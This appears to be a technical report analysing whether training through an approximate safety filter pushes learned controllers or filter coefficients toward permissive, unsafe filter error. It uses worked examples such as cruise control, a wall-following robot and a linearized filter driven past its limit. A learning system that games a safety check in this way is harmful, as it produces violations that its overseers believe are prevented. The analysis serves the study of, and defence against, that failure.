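# Can an outer optimizer learn to exploit the approximation error of an embedded safety filter?

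## What an embedded safety filter is and what would count as exploiting it

A safety filter is a component of a control system that tests each action a controller proposes and replaces any that fails with a nearby one that passes. Engineers place such filters behind learned controllers, typically neural networks that learn by trial and error from a reward (reinforcement learning), because these controllers have no safety guarantee of their own. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter is only as good as its assumptions, and most filters work from an approximation of the safety requirement: a simplified model of the machine, a learned estimate of danger, or a solver that stops early.

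Many developers keep the filter on while the controller is still learning, which makes it an *embedded filter*. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives the usual reasons: the controller trains on the system it will later run on, and the filter can prevent violations during training. But the training procedure, or *outer optimizer*, then adjusts parameters according to how well the whole system performs, and that system includes the filter's errors. It might therefore settle on parameters that score well partly because the filter wrongly lets unsafe actions through.

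### The filter as a projection

Adaptive cruise control offers a simple case. One vehicle follows another. At each time step a learned controller proposes an acceleration, the *proposed action* u⁰, and a filter lowers it if the vehicle would otherwise come too close. Let x stand for the state, meaning the positions and speeds of both vehicles. An action u is safe if g(x, u) ≤ 0, where g is the *true constraint*. Evaluating g would require knowing how hard the lead vehicle is about to brake, so the filter tests a substitute, ĝ, and permits an action if ĝ(x, u) ≤ 0. It returns the *filtered action* u*, the permitted action closest to the proposal:

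u* = argmin over u of ‖u − u⁰‖², subject to ĝ(x, u) ≤ 0.

Geometrically, the filter projects u⁰ onto the set of permitted actions, so a proposal already inside the set passes unchanged. Other filters hand control to a backup controller when the system reaches the edge of the safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design interferes least in principle but can make the motion erratic, whereas a projection corrects smoothly.

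Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, work out such a filter for the two vehicles. Their safety margin is

h = κ(D − 20 m) + v_lead − v,

where D is the distance between the vehicles, v is the follower's speed and κ is 2 per second. The state counts as safe while h ≥ 0, and the filter limits how fast h may fall, which makes h a barrier function. Apart from terms that vanish as the time step shrinks, the limit amounts to a ceiling on acceleration:

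u ≤ κ(v_lead − v) + αh − q.

The coefficient α sets how quickly the filter lets the margin shrink, and q is the hardest braking by the lead vehicle that the filter accounts for. With a single ceiling, the projection reduces to taking the smaller of the proposal and the ceiling.

Suppose the follower drives at 22 m/s, 25 m behind a lead vehicle at 20 m/s, and α is 1 per second. Then h is 8 m/s and the ceiling is 4 − q, in m/s². Lee and colleagues' method gave an average q of 2.10 m/s². With that value, the ceiling is 1.9 m/s², so if the controller proposes 2.5 m/s², the filter returns 1.9 m/s².

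### What training may adjust

Training through a filter is a *bilevel problem*, an outer optimization whose objective depends on the solution of an inner one. Let θ be the *outer parameters*, which the outer optimizer adjusts, and let J measure performance. The outer problem is to maximize J(θ, u*(θ)), and the inner problem is the projection that yields u*(θ), which is solved again at every time step of every drive. Applications differ in where θ enters the problem.

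Most often θ is the weights of the policy, the network that maps states to proposals. It then enters through u⁰ = π_θ(x), and the constraint ĝ stays fixed. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) train policies this way in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, for groups of simulated vehicles with up to 1,200 state variables. Their outer problem minimizes the expected cost of whole trajectories, subject to every control solving the filter's problem. The filter is embedded whether or not the policy receives derivatives through it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare treating the filter as part of the policy, with derivatives, and treating it as part of the unknown environment, without them. They prove that both versions have the same optimal value under mild assumptions.

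Training may also adjust the filter's own coefficients, such as α and q in the vehicle. Then θ enters through the constraint, which becomes ĝ_θ. The aim is to reduce excess caution. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, introduced filters with coefficients that gradient descent can train, and tested them on traffic merging and robot navigation. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, train the controller and coefficients together because they argue that fixed, hand-tuned coefficients don't adapt to the controller and make it overly conservative. Tuning the coefficients doesn't require gradients either. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes an outer optimizer that uses the results of trial runs in a driving simulator to tune α and how often the filter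 solves its problem.

These coefficients can affect both progress and safety. Wang and colleagues built a filter for a simulated race car from a simplified model of the car and raised α from 1 to 2. The average number of track markers passed rose from 120.8 to 125.5, while the share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 98%. Shrinking the safe set slightly, with α still at 2, brought the collision-free share back to 100% and kept nearly all of the progress.

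In meta-learning, finally, θ is a starting point from which a learner adapts to new tasks. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, describe the best-known method, MAML, as a bilevel problem already: the outer level seeks an initialization that a few gradient updates can fit to a new task. For the vehicle, the tasks might be roads with different friction, a kind of variation that *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) also considers. For road i, with loss L_i and step size η, the learner computes

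φ_i = θ − η∇L_i(θ)

and proposes u⁰ = π_φi(x), which the filter then corrects. Here θ reaches the road through two nested inner problems, adaptation and projection, and each may be inexact. The categories can also overlap. Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, a control system for four-legged robots, adapt the filter's α and a risk coefficient by meta-gradients. A low risk coefficient favours agility and a high one caution, and the designers confine both coefficients to fixed intervals.

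### Permissive and cautious error

The *gap* is the filter's error about the constraint:

e(x, u) = ĝ(x, u) − g(x, u).

When e is negative, the filter understates danger and the error is *permissive*. When e is positive, the filter overstates danger and the error is *cautious*. In the cruise-control example, if the lead vehicle actually brakes at rate b, the true ceiling is 4 − b but the filter uses 4 − q, so the gap is e = q − b. If the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the true ceiling is −1 m/s², so the follower must brake, but the filter returns an acceleration of 1.9 m/s². The gap is −2.9. If the lead vehicle holds its speed instead, the gap for the same filter is +2.1, and the filter has cut a proposal of 2.5 m/s² that was safe.

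The value of q determines the balance between them. Lee and colleagues set it from 10,000 sampled accelerations of the lead vehicle, aiming for an 80% chance of staying safe over ten time steps. A worst-case design would set q to 8 m/s², the hardest braking possible in their simulation. It would never be permissive, but its ceiling would be 5.90 m/s² lower on average.

A permissive error does harm only where it changes the filter's verdict, which happens when ĝ ≤ 0 but g > 0. Wang and colleagues count similar errors over states. A state is "false safe" if the filter wrongly treats it as safe and "false unsafe" if the filter wrongly treats it as unsafe, and they note that only a false safe can directly compromise safety. They computed the true safe set of a simple simulated car and compared several filters against it. One hand-designed filter had a false safe rate of 25.51%. A learned filter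 had a false safe rate of zero and a false unsafe rate of 36.83%, yet the car passed more markers with it (90.46 on average) than with a filter based on the true safe set (80.05). Error rates over the whole state space are therefore a poor guide to the errors a particular controller will meet, because those depend on which states it visits, and training changes that.

The gap describes *model error*: the filter solves the wrong problem. There is also *solver error*, where the filter solves its problem inexactly. Rearranging the definition of e shows how the two combine at the action the filter returns:

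g(x, u*) = ĝ(x, u*) − e(x, u*).

An exact solver guarantees ĝ(x, u*) ≤ 0, so any true violation must come from the gap. If the solver stops at 2.2 m/s² instead of 1.9, it leaves ĝ at 0.3, and with the lead vehicle braking at 5 m/s² the true violation grows from 2.9 to 3.2. Many designs have both the gap and solver error. In *FAITH* (2026), a safety critic (a learned estimate of later violations) defines the permitted actions, and a second network only approximates the projection onto them. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines learned constraint parameters with a solver that runs for about ten iterations.

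The word *relaxation* can refer to errors in either direction. In general it means replacing a set or a problem with a larger, easier one that contains it. Some filters and verification methods enlarge the set of states that the system might reach, and then require all of them to be safe. This kind of relaxation is cautious. For example, raising q from 2.10 to 8 makes the filter account for more possible futures and permit fewer actions.

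A change to the filter is permissive if it enlarges the set of permitted actions. Designers make such changes mainly to keep the filter's problem solvable. In the worked example, a worst-case q of 8 would require braking at 4 m/s², but the simulated vehicle can brake at no more than 2.94 m/s², so no action would pass. Unmodelled dynamics or sensor noise often make hard constraints infeasible in practice, according to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024). The common remedy is a slack variable, an amount by which the action may exceed the limit, subject to a penalty. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a deployed filter with such a slack, and Zhang and colleagues include one with a large penalty, as a last resort. Each unit of slack used lowers the effective ĝ, and therefore the gap,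 by one unit.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation means that training makes permissive error larger or more frequent because this raises the score on the outer objective. An optimizer can do this without intent, by moving parameters toward higher scores.

The "because" calls for a comparison between two training runs that share their starting parameters, tasks, objective and budget. One run trains through the approximate filter and ends at θ̂. The matched run trains through an accurate filter and ends at θ°. Since an accurate filter has no permissive error of its own, the comparison is informative only if the approximate filter then runs behind both trained controllers. Let

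P(θ) = E[max(0, −e(x, u*))]

be the average permissive error over the states and filtered actions that arise in this test. Exploitation has occurred if P(θ̂) exceeds P(θ°) and the objective gains from the excess: θ̂ scores higher than θ° behind the approximate filter, and the advantage shrinks or disappears behind the accurate one. Where the trained parameter has no counterpart in an accurate filter, as with q, its value before training can serve as the baseline.

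In Lee and colleagues' vehicle simulations, the lead vehicle brakes at random, whatever the follower does. The policy therefore cannot influence the gap q − b, and P is the same for every policy, although an outer optimizer with access to q could still change it. Now suppose that the policy also chooses the lane, and that lead vehicles brake harder in a crowded fast lane. A policy that gains time in the fast lane will meet more braking beyond 2.10 m/s². If the policy from the matched run, where the filter accounts for the harder braking, would have stayed in the other lane, the difference counts as exploitation.

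Ordinary filter error can cause failures even when the controller is not trained. Wang and colleagues tested all their filters with the same fixed controller, and 32 of 100 runs ended in a collision with the filter that had a false safe rate of 25.51%. Lee and colleagues also used a fixed rule as their controller. When they set q by a less careful method, which gave an average of 1.56 m/s², 52% of 10,000 trials met the safety target, short of the required 85%. Such failures also appear in P(θ°), so they cancel out of the difference in the comparison above.

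A policy may also rely on its filter without exploiting it. Every proposal above 1.9 m/s² in the example leads to the same filtered action and the same reward, so training doesn't favor a proposal of 2 over one of 20. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing* and show that a policy can settle on unsafe proposals as a result. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) makes the related criticism that a filter which overrides unsafe actions keeps the policy from learning to avoid them. Reliance can be a serious weakness if someone later removes the filter. But while an accurate filter is in place, the actions that reach the road are safe, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under such a filter need not reduce performance compared with the best safe policy. Exploitation requires an inaccurate filter, because only then can the filtered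 actions be unsafe.

Exploitation by an outside attacker is also a separate case. A driver who brakes sharply to provoke a collision takes advantage of a low q but does not change the follower's parameters. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses "exploitability" in this sense, to mean what an opponent in a game can gain against a robot's policy. In this report, the pressure to exploit the filter comes from the robot's own training objective and does not require an adversary.

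The question is whether, and under what conditions, an outer optimizer training through the approximations that working filters use arrives at parameters with more permissive error than it would have reached through an accurate filter.

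## How the training gradient passes through a filter

Gradient-based training estimates how the score changes with each parameter, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. With a filter between the policy and the machine, the score depends on the filtered action u*. Training can therefore move the policy toward a permissive error only through changes that affect u*, either now or at a later time step. For a filter with one linear limit, a short calculation shows which changes affect u*.

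### One active constraint

Suppose the filter permits an action u if aᵀu ≤ b. The vector a and the number b may depend on the state and on the filter's coefficients. If the proposal u⁰ exceeds the limit, the constraint is *active*, and the closest permitted action lies on the boundary aᵀu = b. The shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to a, so u* = u⁰ − ta for some number t. Substituting this into aᵀu* = b gives t = (aᵀu⁰ − b)/‖a‖², and therefore

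u* = u⁰ − a(aᵀu⁰ − b)/‖a‖².

The derivatives with respect to the proposal and the limit are

∂u*/∂u⁰ = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² and ∂u*/∂b = a/‖a‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. The first derivative deletes any change parallel to a and keeps the rest. To see the effect of a itself, note that aᵀu* = b must keep holding while the constraint is active, so small changes satisfy

aᵀdu* = db − u*ᵀda.

The left side measures how far the filtered action moves across the old boundary. Changing a or b can move it across, but changing the proposed action can only move it along the boundary, because the proposed action does not appear on the right side.

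A robot drives alongside a wall and chooses two speeds, one toward the wall and one forward. The filter caps the speed toward the wall at 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s toward the wall and 1 m/s forward, the filter returns 0.5 and 1. Proposing 3 m/s toward the wall does not change the output, but a change in forward speed passes through in full. If the cap instead rises by 0.1 m/s with each metre along the wall, while the truly safe speed stays at 0.5 m/s, then four metres further on the same proposal produces 0.9 m/s toward the wall, and the gap is −0.4. The policy has reached a permissive error by using its forward speed, which the filter does not change, to change the state.

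In the cruise-control filter, a is 1 and b is the ceiling κ(v_lead − v) + αh − q. While the filter is correcting, the derivative of the filtered acceleration is zero with respect to the proposal, −1 with respect to q, and h with respect to α. In the example, h was 8 m/s, so raising α from 1 to 1.05 per second raises the filtered acceleration from 1.9 to 2.3 m/s². An outer optimizer that can adjust these coefficients moves the boundary directly, while a policy can move it only by changing the state. If the follower drives 1 m/s slower, the filter's ceiling and the true ceiling both rise by 3 m/s², so the gap between them stays the same. Reaching other states helps the policy exploit the filter only if the gap differs between those states, as it does along the wall.

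When the filter permits a proposal, ∂u*/∂u⁰ = I and the whole gradient reaches the policy. This holds even for proposals that the filter permits by mistake.

### Several constraints and cheaper gradients

Most filters have several limits, Au ≤ b, with one row of A for each. The projection is then a quadratic program, which a solver handles numerically: minimize ½‖u − u⁰‖² subject to Au ≤ b. There is usually no single formula to differentiate, but the solution must satisfy optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions. Two of them are

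u* − u⁰ + Aᵀλ = 0 and λᵢ(Aᵢu* − bᵢ) = 0 for every i.

The multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 measures how strongly limit i holds the action back, and it is zero if that limit is slack. *Implicit differentiation* uses the fact that these conditions must still hold after a small change in the inputs. Let A_S contain the rows with positive multipliers, and hold it fixed. Differentiating gives two linear equations,

du* + A_Sᵀdλ_S = du⁰ and A_S du* = db_S,

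and, if the rows of A_S are independent, their solution is

du* = (I − A_Sᵀ(A_S A_Sᵀ)⁻¹A_S) du⁰ + A_Sᵀ(A_S A_Sᵀ)⁻¹ db_S.

With a single row, this reduces to the earlier derivatives. Each additional independent active limit removes one more direction from the gradient. At a corner where two limits meet in a two-dimensional action space, small changes in the proposal don't change the filtered action at all. The derivative also jumps when a limit switches between active and slack. Li and colleagues handle these points with generalized Jacobians, which collect the values that the derivative approaches from nearby points.

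Solving these equations at every time step of every trajectory is expensive. Li and colleagues therefore compute the projection by repeating a simple operation T until its output stops changing, at a fixed point y* = T(y*). The vector y holds the action and one slack variable per limit. Implicit differentiation of the fixed point gives

dy*/dθ = (I − ∂T/∂y)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ.

*Jacobian-free backpropagation* replaces the inverse matrix with the identity and keeps only ∂T/∂θ. The program runs the solver without recording derivatives, then applies T once more while recording them. This reduces the computation per time step from the order of (m + c)³ + (m + c)²p to (m + c)p, where m is the number of action variables, c the number of limits and p the number of policy parameters.

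The approximation changes which signals reach the policy. For one active limit, differentiating Li and colleagues' operation gives an approximate ∂u*/∂u⁰ of

ζ(I − aaᵀ/(1 + ‖a‖²)),

where ζ is a step size between 0 and 1. The component along a shrinks but does not vanish. In the cruise-control case the approximate derivative is ζ/2, although the exact one is zero. The policy therefore receives updates for changes in its proposal that have no effect on the filtered action. The action itself still stays on the filter's side of the boundary, because the solver computes it in full and only the derivative is approximate.

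Li and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the noise and the conditioning of the problem, this approximate gradient still points in a direction that lowers the expected cost. They compared the Jacobian-free method with exact implicit differentiation and with differentiating every solver step. For 50 simple simulated vehicles, exact differentiation gave a lower running cost than the Jacobian-free method (75.87 against 82.28). For 100 quadcopters, only the Jacobian-free method finished training, using about 2 GB of graphics memory, while both alternatives exceeded the 16 GB limit. The filters in these tests use the simulator's own equations of motion, which left little permissive error for training to exploit, so the results concern running cost and scale.

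### Filter in the environment or in the policy

A developer can also train without differentiating the filter. Markgraf and colleagues compare training with and without the filter's derivative in actor-critic methods, where a policy (the actor) learns from a second network (the critic) that estimates future reward. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic estimates the value of the policy's proposed actions, and the filter affects training only through the data. If the filter is treated as part of the policy, the critic estimates the value of the filtered actions, and the policy's gradient includes the filter's derivative ∂u*/∂u⁰.

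The proof that both arrangements have the same optimal value relies on the chain from state to proposal to filtered action to next state being the same in both. The arrangements differ only in where the policy ends and the environment begins. Any policy over permitted actions can also serve as a policy over proposals, since the filter leaves permitted actions unchanged. The proof assumes that the permitted set is convex, so that each proposal has exactly one closest permitted action.

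For some algorithms, even the individual updates agree. A stochastic policy draws its proposals at random, and a common way to train it raises the probability of proposals that turned out better than expected:

∇J = E[Â ∇_θ log π_θ(u⁰ | x)].

The estimated advantage in this formula is how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted for that state. If the critic rates only states, every quantity in the formula is the same in both arrangements. Markgraf and colleagues prove that training from the same starting parameters then produces the same parameters at every step.

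With deterministic policies, which map each state to one proposal, the effect of action aliasing depends on whether the filter belongs to the environment or the policy. All forbidden proposals along the same perpendicular to the boundary have the same outcome. If the filter belongs to the environment, a perfect critic is therefore flat in that direction, though an imperfect one may retain some slope by accident. If the filter belongs to the policy, the matrix ∂u*/∂u⁰ is rank-deficient whenever the filter is correcting, so it removes at least one direction from the gradient regardless of the critic.

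Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a single state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic on random actions and then took 50 gradient steps on the proposal. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best safe action. With the filter in the environment, it never entered the safe set, and even its projection missed the best safe action. With the filter in the policy, it made no progress perpendicular to the boundary.

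The usual remedy is to penalize the squared distance between the proposed and filtered actions, w‖u⁰ − u*‖². If the filter is in the environment, developers subtract this penalty from the reward, so the critic also learns to account for later corrections. If the filter is in the policy, they can add the penalty to the policy's loss, but it then covers only the current action, and its gradient is zero once the proposal reaches the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate penalty critic, which estimates the total of future penalties and can move proposals into the interior of the safe set. All three remedies penalize only corrections, so a proposal that the filter wrongly permits incurs no penalty at that step.

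They tested the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each method seven times and evaluated each run on ten random seeds. The table gives mean returns (higher is better) for TD3, a standard algorithm with deterministic policies. The penalty columns show returns for the best of four weights w from 0.1 to 2.

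| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, added loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacle course | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, placing the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With penalties, at least one policy variant always matched or beat the penalized environment version in the paper's statistical tests, though results varied widely between runs. Differentiating the filter took about 4 to 12 times as long.

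The penalties changed how much the policies relied on the filter, but not always in the same direction. On the quadrotor, the filter made an average of 194 corrections per evaluation with the unpenalized environment version and 46 with the largest penalty. With A2C, an algorithm with stochastic policies, the largest reward penalty raised the average on the obstacle course from 57 corrections to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1. Both unpenalized arrangements gave identical results with A2C on every task, as the proof predicts.

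### Whether exploitation needs a differentiable filter

Markgraf and colleagues built their filters from safe sets that allow for bounded disturbances, so they did not test exploitation. Their proofs are still relevant, because neither requires the permitted actions to be safe. If the filter wrongly permits a high-reward action, the best achievable score includes that reward whether the filter is in the policy or the environment. Where the updates are identical, any exploitation that occurs with the filter in the policy also occurs with it in the environment. A developer therefore cannot rule out exploitation by blocking derivatives at the filter.

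In the wall example, a stochastic policy drives forward by different amounts on different attempts. If speed toward the wall earns reward, the attempts that reach the laxer stretch earn more, and the update makes the actions proposed in them more likely. The critic learns to assign a higher value to states on that stretch. Neither network needs the filter's equations, because the rewards reflect where the filter is lax.

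For the actor-critic methods in this comparison, the main route is through the critic rather than the filter's derivative. In both arrangements, the benefit of reaching a state with a more permissive boundary enters through the critic's estimate of later reward. The derivative of u* with respect to u⁰ describes only how the filter responds in a fixed state, where the boundary cannot move. The filter's derivatives with respect to the state enter the gradient only when training differentiates through whole trajectories.

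Searches without gradients can also find lax settings. The Bayesian optimization of α described earlier compares the results of trial runs. Two runs of the cruise controller with different values of q would be enough to show that the lower value allows faster driving. But such methods must try a setting, or visit a state, before its advantage can influence them. With a differentiable filter, the optimizer can use nearby data to tell which way to change the parameters, which may speed up the search when there are many of them.

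### Differentiable simulators and smooth filters

A differentiable simulator supplies the derivatives of the motion and the reward, so training can use the chain rule to compute how an action affects later rewards. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) adds a safety filter to this calculation. The learning algorithm, SHAC, follows each trajectory for a fixed number of steps and uses a critic to estimate the reward after that, because gradients over long trajectories can explode or vanish.

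The deleted directions matter more here because the matrix ∂u*/∂u⁰ multiplies every gradient that reaches the policy. Walter and colleagues prove that whenever the filter corrects a d-dimensional action, this matrix has rank at most d − 1. The pendulum has one action variable, so any correction reduces the rank to zero and removes the reward gradient. Two of ten pendulum training runs with the projection got stuck, compared with one of ten without a filter. On a quadrotor, the mean return was −157 without a filter and −333 with the projection. Adding the squared correction distance to the loss restored most of the lost performance.

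They also tested a *ray mask*, which pulls every action toward the centre of the safe set, including actions that are already safe. Its derivative has full rank, so no gradient direction is lost, although the component along the pull shrinks. The quadrotor's return was −251 with this filter. Another variant kept the ray mask but replaced its derivative with the identity matrix. This gives correct directions if the best action is safe, but can lead to the wrong boundary point if it isn't. One or two of the ten runs on each task got stuck with this variant. These filters also rely on safe sets that account for modelling error, so the results show how well the training signal survives, but not what happens when a set is too large.

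A further group of filters blends the proposal with a safe fallback. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, introduce one called AutoSafe, which executes

u* = (1 − λ)u⁰ + λu_safe.

When a filter switches abruptly to the fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, and every component of the gradient vanishes. A blending filter mixes the policy's action with the fallback action, whose weight λ rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. For a given state, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the policy's action is (1 − λ)I, so the gradient shrinks equally in all directions and vanishes only when λ reaches 1.

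The designers also let training adjust how sharply λ rises. With a safety margin Δ scaled from 1 (clearly safe) to 0 (at the boundary), the weight is

λ = (exp(p(1 − Δ)) − 1)/(exp(p) − 1).

At a margin of 0.5, λ is 0.27 if p is 2 and 0.05 if p is 6, so a larger p delays the intervention. The gradient reaches p through the executed action, so training adjusts this filter coefficient to increase reward. Cao and colleagues observed the effect on a cart that balances a pole. The fallback always steered the cart toward position 0, and they moved the task's target 0.1 m and then 0.2 m away from it. As the two goals conflicted more, p rose and the fallback received less weight.

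This caused no violations in AutoSafe's tests on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each, because p has fixed bounds and a separate rule sets λ to 1 once the measured margin runs out. But that rule depends on the margin being measured accurately. If the measurement understates the danger, early intervention provides a buffer against the error, and training that raises p removes some of that buffer.

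Cao and colleagues also ran AdaLam, an earlier method that has no such rule and trains its blending weight only for performance. They report that violations rose sharply as the fallback's weight fell. On a simulated quadrotor, AdaLam averaged 47,150 violations, with a standard deviation of about 49,800, compared with 2,437 for the same kind of learner without a filter. On a blood glucose task, it had no violations. The quadrotor result shows that training can weaken a safety component when nothing constrains the weight. It does not meet the earlier definition of exploitation, because there was no matched run with an accurate filter and the violations brought no clear gain. AdaLam's mean return on the quadrotor task was 89, against 741 for AutoSafe.

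## Which filter errors the outer objective rewards

When a filter corrects an action, loosening the filter's limit moves the corrected action past the old boundary. An outer optimizer that can influence the limit will tend to loosen it if that movement raises the score.

### The value of a looser limit

Take a projection filter with one active limit, aᵀu ≤ b. Raising b moves the filtered action at the rate a/‖a‖². If ∇J is the gradient of the outer objective J with respect to the action, evaluated at u*, the chain rule gives

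∂J/∂b = aᵀ∇J/‖a‖².

The filter's constraint here is ĝ = aᵀu − b, and a points out of the permitted set. The rate is positive if J rises in that direction. If the true constraint stays the same, raising b by one unit lowers the gap e by one unit, so the formula also gives the gain in score per unit decrease in e.

In the cruise-control filter, a is 1, and the rate is the reward for one extra m/s² of acceleration. If that reward is one point, lowering q from 2.1 to 1.6 m/s² raises the ceiling from 1.9 to 2.4 m/s² and the score by half a point at that time step. The gain is the same however hard the lead vehicle brakes, unless the objective penalizes coming too close.

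The rate can also be negative, because a projection returns the permitted action closest to the proposal, which may not be the one with the best score. For example, if fuel costs make 1.5 m/s² the best acceleration and the filter reduces an untrained policy's proposal from 2.5 to 1.9 m/s², the result is still too high, and a looser limit would lower the score. Once the policy learns to propose 1.5 m/s², it no longer triggers the filter. In a well-trained system, the limits that remain active are therefore mostly those that block higher-scoring actions.

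### The envelope theorem

Some inner problems maximize the outer objective itself, subject to the filter's constraint, instead of staying close to a proposal. The *envelope theorem*, a standard result in economics, gives the derivative of the best achievable score in such a problem. Let

V(θ) = max over u of J(u, θ), subject to ĝ_θ(u) ≤ 0,

and suppose that the constraint binds at the solution u*. The derivation has three steps.

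1. By the chain rule, dV/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∇J · du*/dθ.
2. At a constrained maximum, the objective has no slope along the boundary, so ∇J = λ∇ĝ for some multiplier λ ≥ 0.
3. The constraint stays at zero as θ changes, so ∇ĝ · du*/dθ = −∂ĝ/∂θ.

The true constraint g does not depend on θ, and ĝ = g + e, so ∂ĝ/∂θ = ∂e/∂θ. Putting the steps together gives

dV/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − λ ∂e/∂θ.

Wherever the constraint binds with a positive multiplier λ, changes in θ that lower e raise the score through the last term, so gradient ascent favors them. The multiplier is the rate at which the score rises as the constraint is loosened. If the constraint doesn't bind, λ is zero and the filter's error has no effect on the score. The lecture notes *The Envelope Theorem* prove the formula for any number of constraints, with one such term for each, assuming that the solution is differentiable in θ. Milgrom and Segal's *Envelope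 Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2002) shows that the usual formula holds wherever the value function V is differentiable, even if the set of options has no convenient structure.

Once the policy has found the best point on the boundary, the projection formula gives the same rate at which J rises as the limit is relaxed, because ∇J = λa there and so aᵀ∇J/‖a‖² = λ. The multiplier that a projection's solver reports is a different number, which measures how far the proposal overshoots the limit. With a ceiling of 1.9, it is 0.6 for a proposal of 2.5 and 18.1 for a proposal of 20, although both lead to the same filtered action and score. A developer who wants to know how strongly training pushes on a limit needs the rate of change in J, not the solver's multiplier.

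If θ is the weights of a policy, it affects the constraint through the states that the system reaches. At a later state x(θ), the constraint's contribution is

−λ (∂g/∂x + ∂e/∂x) · dx/dθ.

The first part rewards reaching states that are truly safer, where a good policy should go anyway, while the second rewards reaching states where the filter's error is more permissive. A unit of slack adds the same reward whichever source it comes from. In the wall example, where the filter's cap rises by 0.1 m/s per metre, suppose speed toward the wall earns one point per m/s. Each metre forward then adds 0.1 points at every later step where the cap binds, and all of that gain comes from the error.

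### When lowering the gap is harmful

While the constraint binds, ĝ is zero at the filtered action, so a positive gap leaves a margin of that size and a negative gap causes a violation of that size. The incentive term does not change as e passes through zero. Suppose the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². Lowering q from 6 to 5 removes unnecessary caution, and lowering it from 5 to 4 creates a violation of 1 m/s². Either change raises the ceiling by 1 m/s² and earns the same reward. An optimizer that starts by removing unnecessary caution can therefore go on to create violations.

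If the designer can prove that e is never negative, however, then g(x, u*) ≤ 0 for every θ, and the same incentive can only recover lost performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) describes a controller of this kind, which plans for every disturbance in an assumed set. Learning tunes the controller's parameters, and the algorithm recomputes its safety margins after an update. A violation can occur only if a disturbance falls outside the assumed set. The proof has to cover every θ that training might reach, because e could start positive and become negative during ascent.

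With several constraints, training gains most by cutting margins where the multiplier is highest. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (Wang, Van Parys and Stellato, 2023) gives an example in which this is legitimate. A decision must have a 90% chance of covering two independent, normally distributed quantities together. Each standard deviation of margin adds four times as much to the minimized objective for the second quantity as for the first. Equal margins of 1.63 standard deviations meet the target, but margins of 2.13 and 1.37 also meet it and add 6.6% less to the objective. The requirement on the true joint probability forces the first margin to grow as the second shrinks. Without that requirement, cutting both margins would lower the objective further.

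### A worked example

Suppose that an action u is safe if u² ≤ 1, the objective is J = u, and the policy always proposes u⁰ = 3. The filter uses a linearization: it replaces the curve u² with its tangent at a point θ, which the outer optimizer can adjust. Its constraint is

ĝ = θ² + 2θ(u − θ) − 1 ≤ 0,

which for positive θ means u ≤ (1 + θ²)/(2θ). An exact filter would return u = 1 for every θ, so training would gain nothing by changing it.

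Subtracting the true constraint, u² − 1, leaves the gap

e = −(u − θ)².

A tangent to this curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so the error is never cautious. One more unit of u raises J by 1 and ĝ by 2θ, so the multiplier is λ = 1/(2θ). Since ∂e/∂θ = 2(u − θ), the envelope formula gives

dJ/dθ = −(u* − θ)/θ.

For θ between 0 and 1, the filter's limit lies above θ. While that limit binds, the slope is negative, so gradient ascent lowers θ.

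| θ | Filtered action u* | True value of u² | Gap e | Slope dJ/dθ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.025 | 1.05 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | −0.56 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 6.76 | −5.76 | −12 |

The filtered action rises faster as θ falls, so each ascent step moves θ further than the last. With a step size of 0.1, seven steps take θ from 0.8 to 0.29 and the filtered action from 1.025 to 1.86. The eighth step takes θ below zero, where the tangent slopes the other way, so the filter no longer imposes an upper limit and passes the proposal of 3 unchanged.

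At θ = 1, the tangent touches the curve at the safety limit, and the filter returns the correct action, u = 1. This setting has the lowest score, because (1 + θ²)/(2θ) is smallest at θ = 1. The score's slope is zero there, but training that starts slightly to either side moves away from θ = 1.

Limiting how far the action may lie from the tangent point bounds the error but does not remove the incentive to exploit it. If the filter also requires |u − θ| ≤ 0.2, the gap cannot fall below −0.04, so u² cannot exceed 1.04. Ascent in small steps from θ = 0.8 now ends near θ = 0.82, with u at about 1.02.

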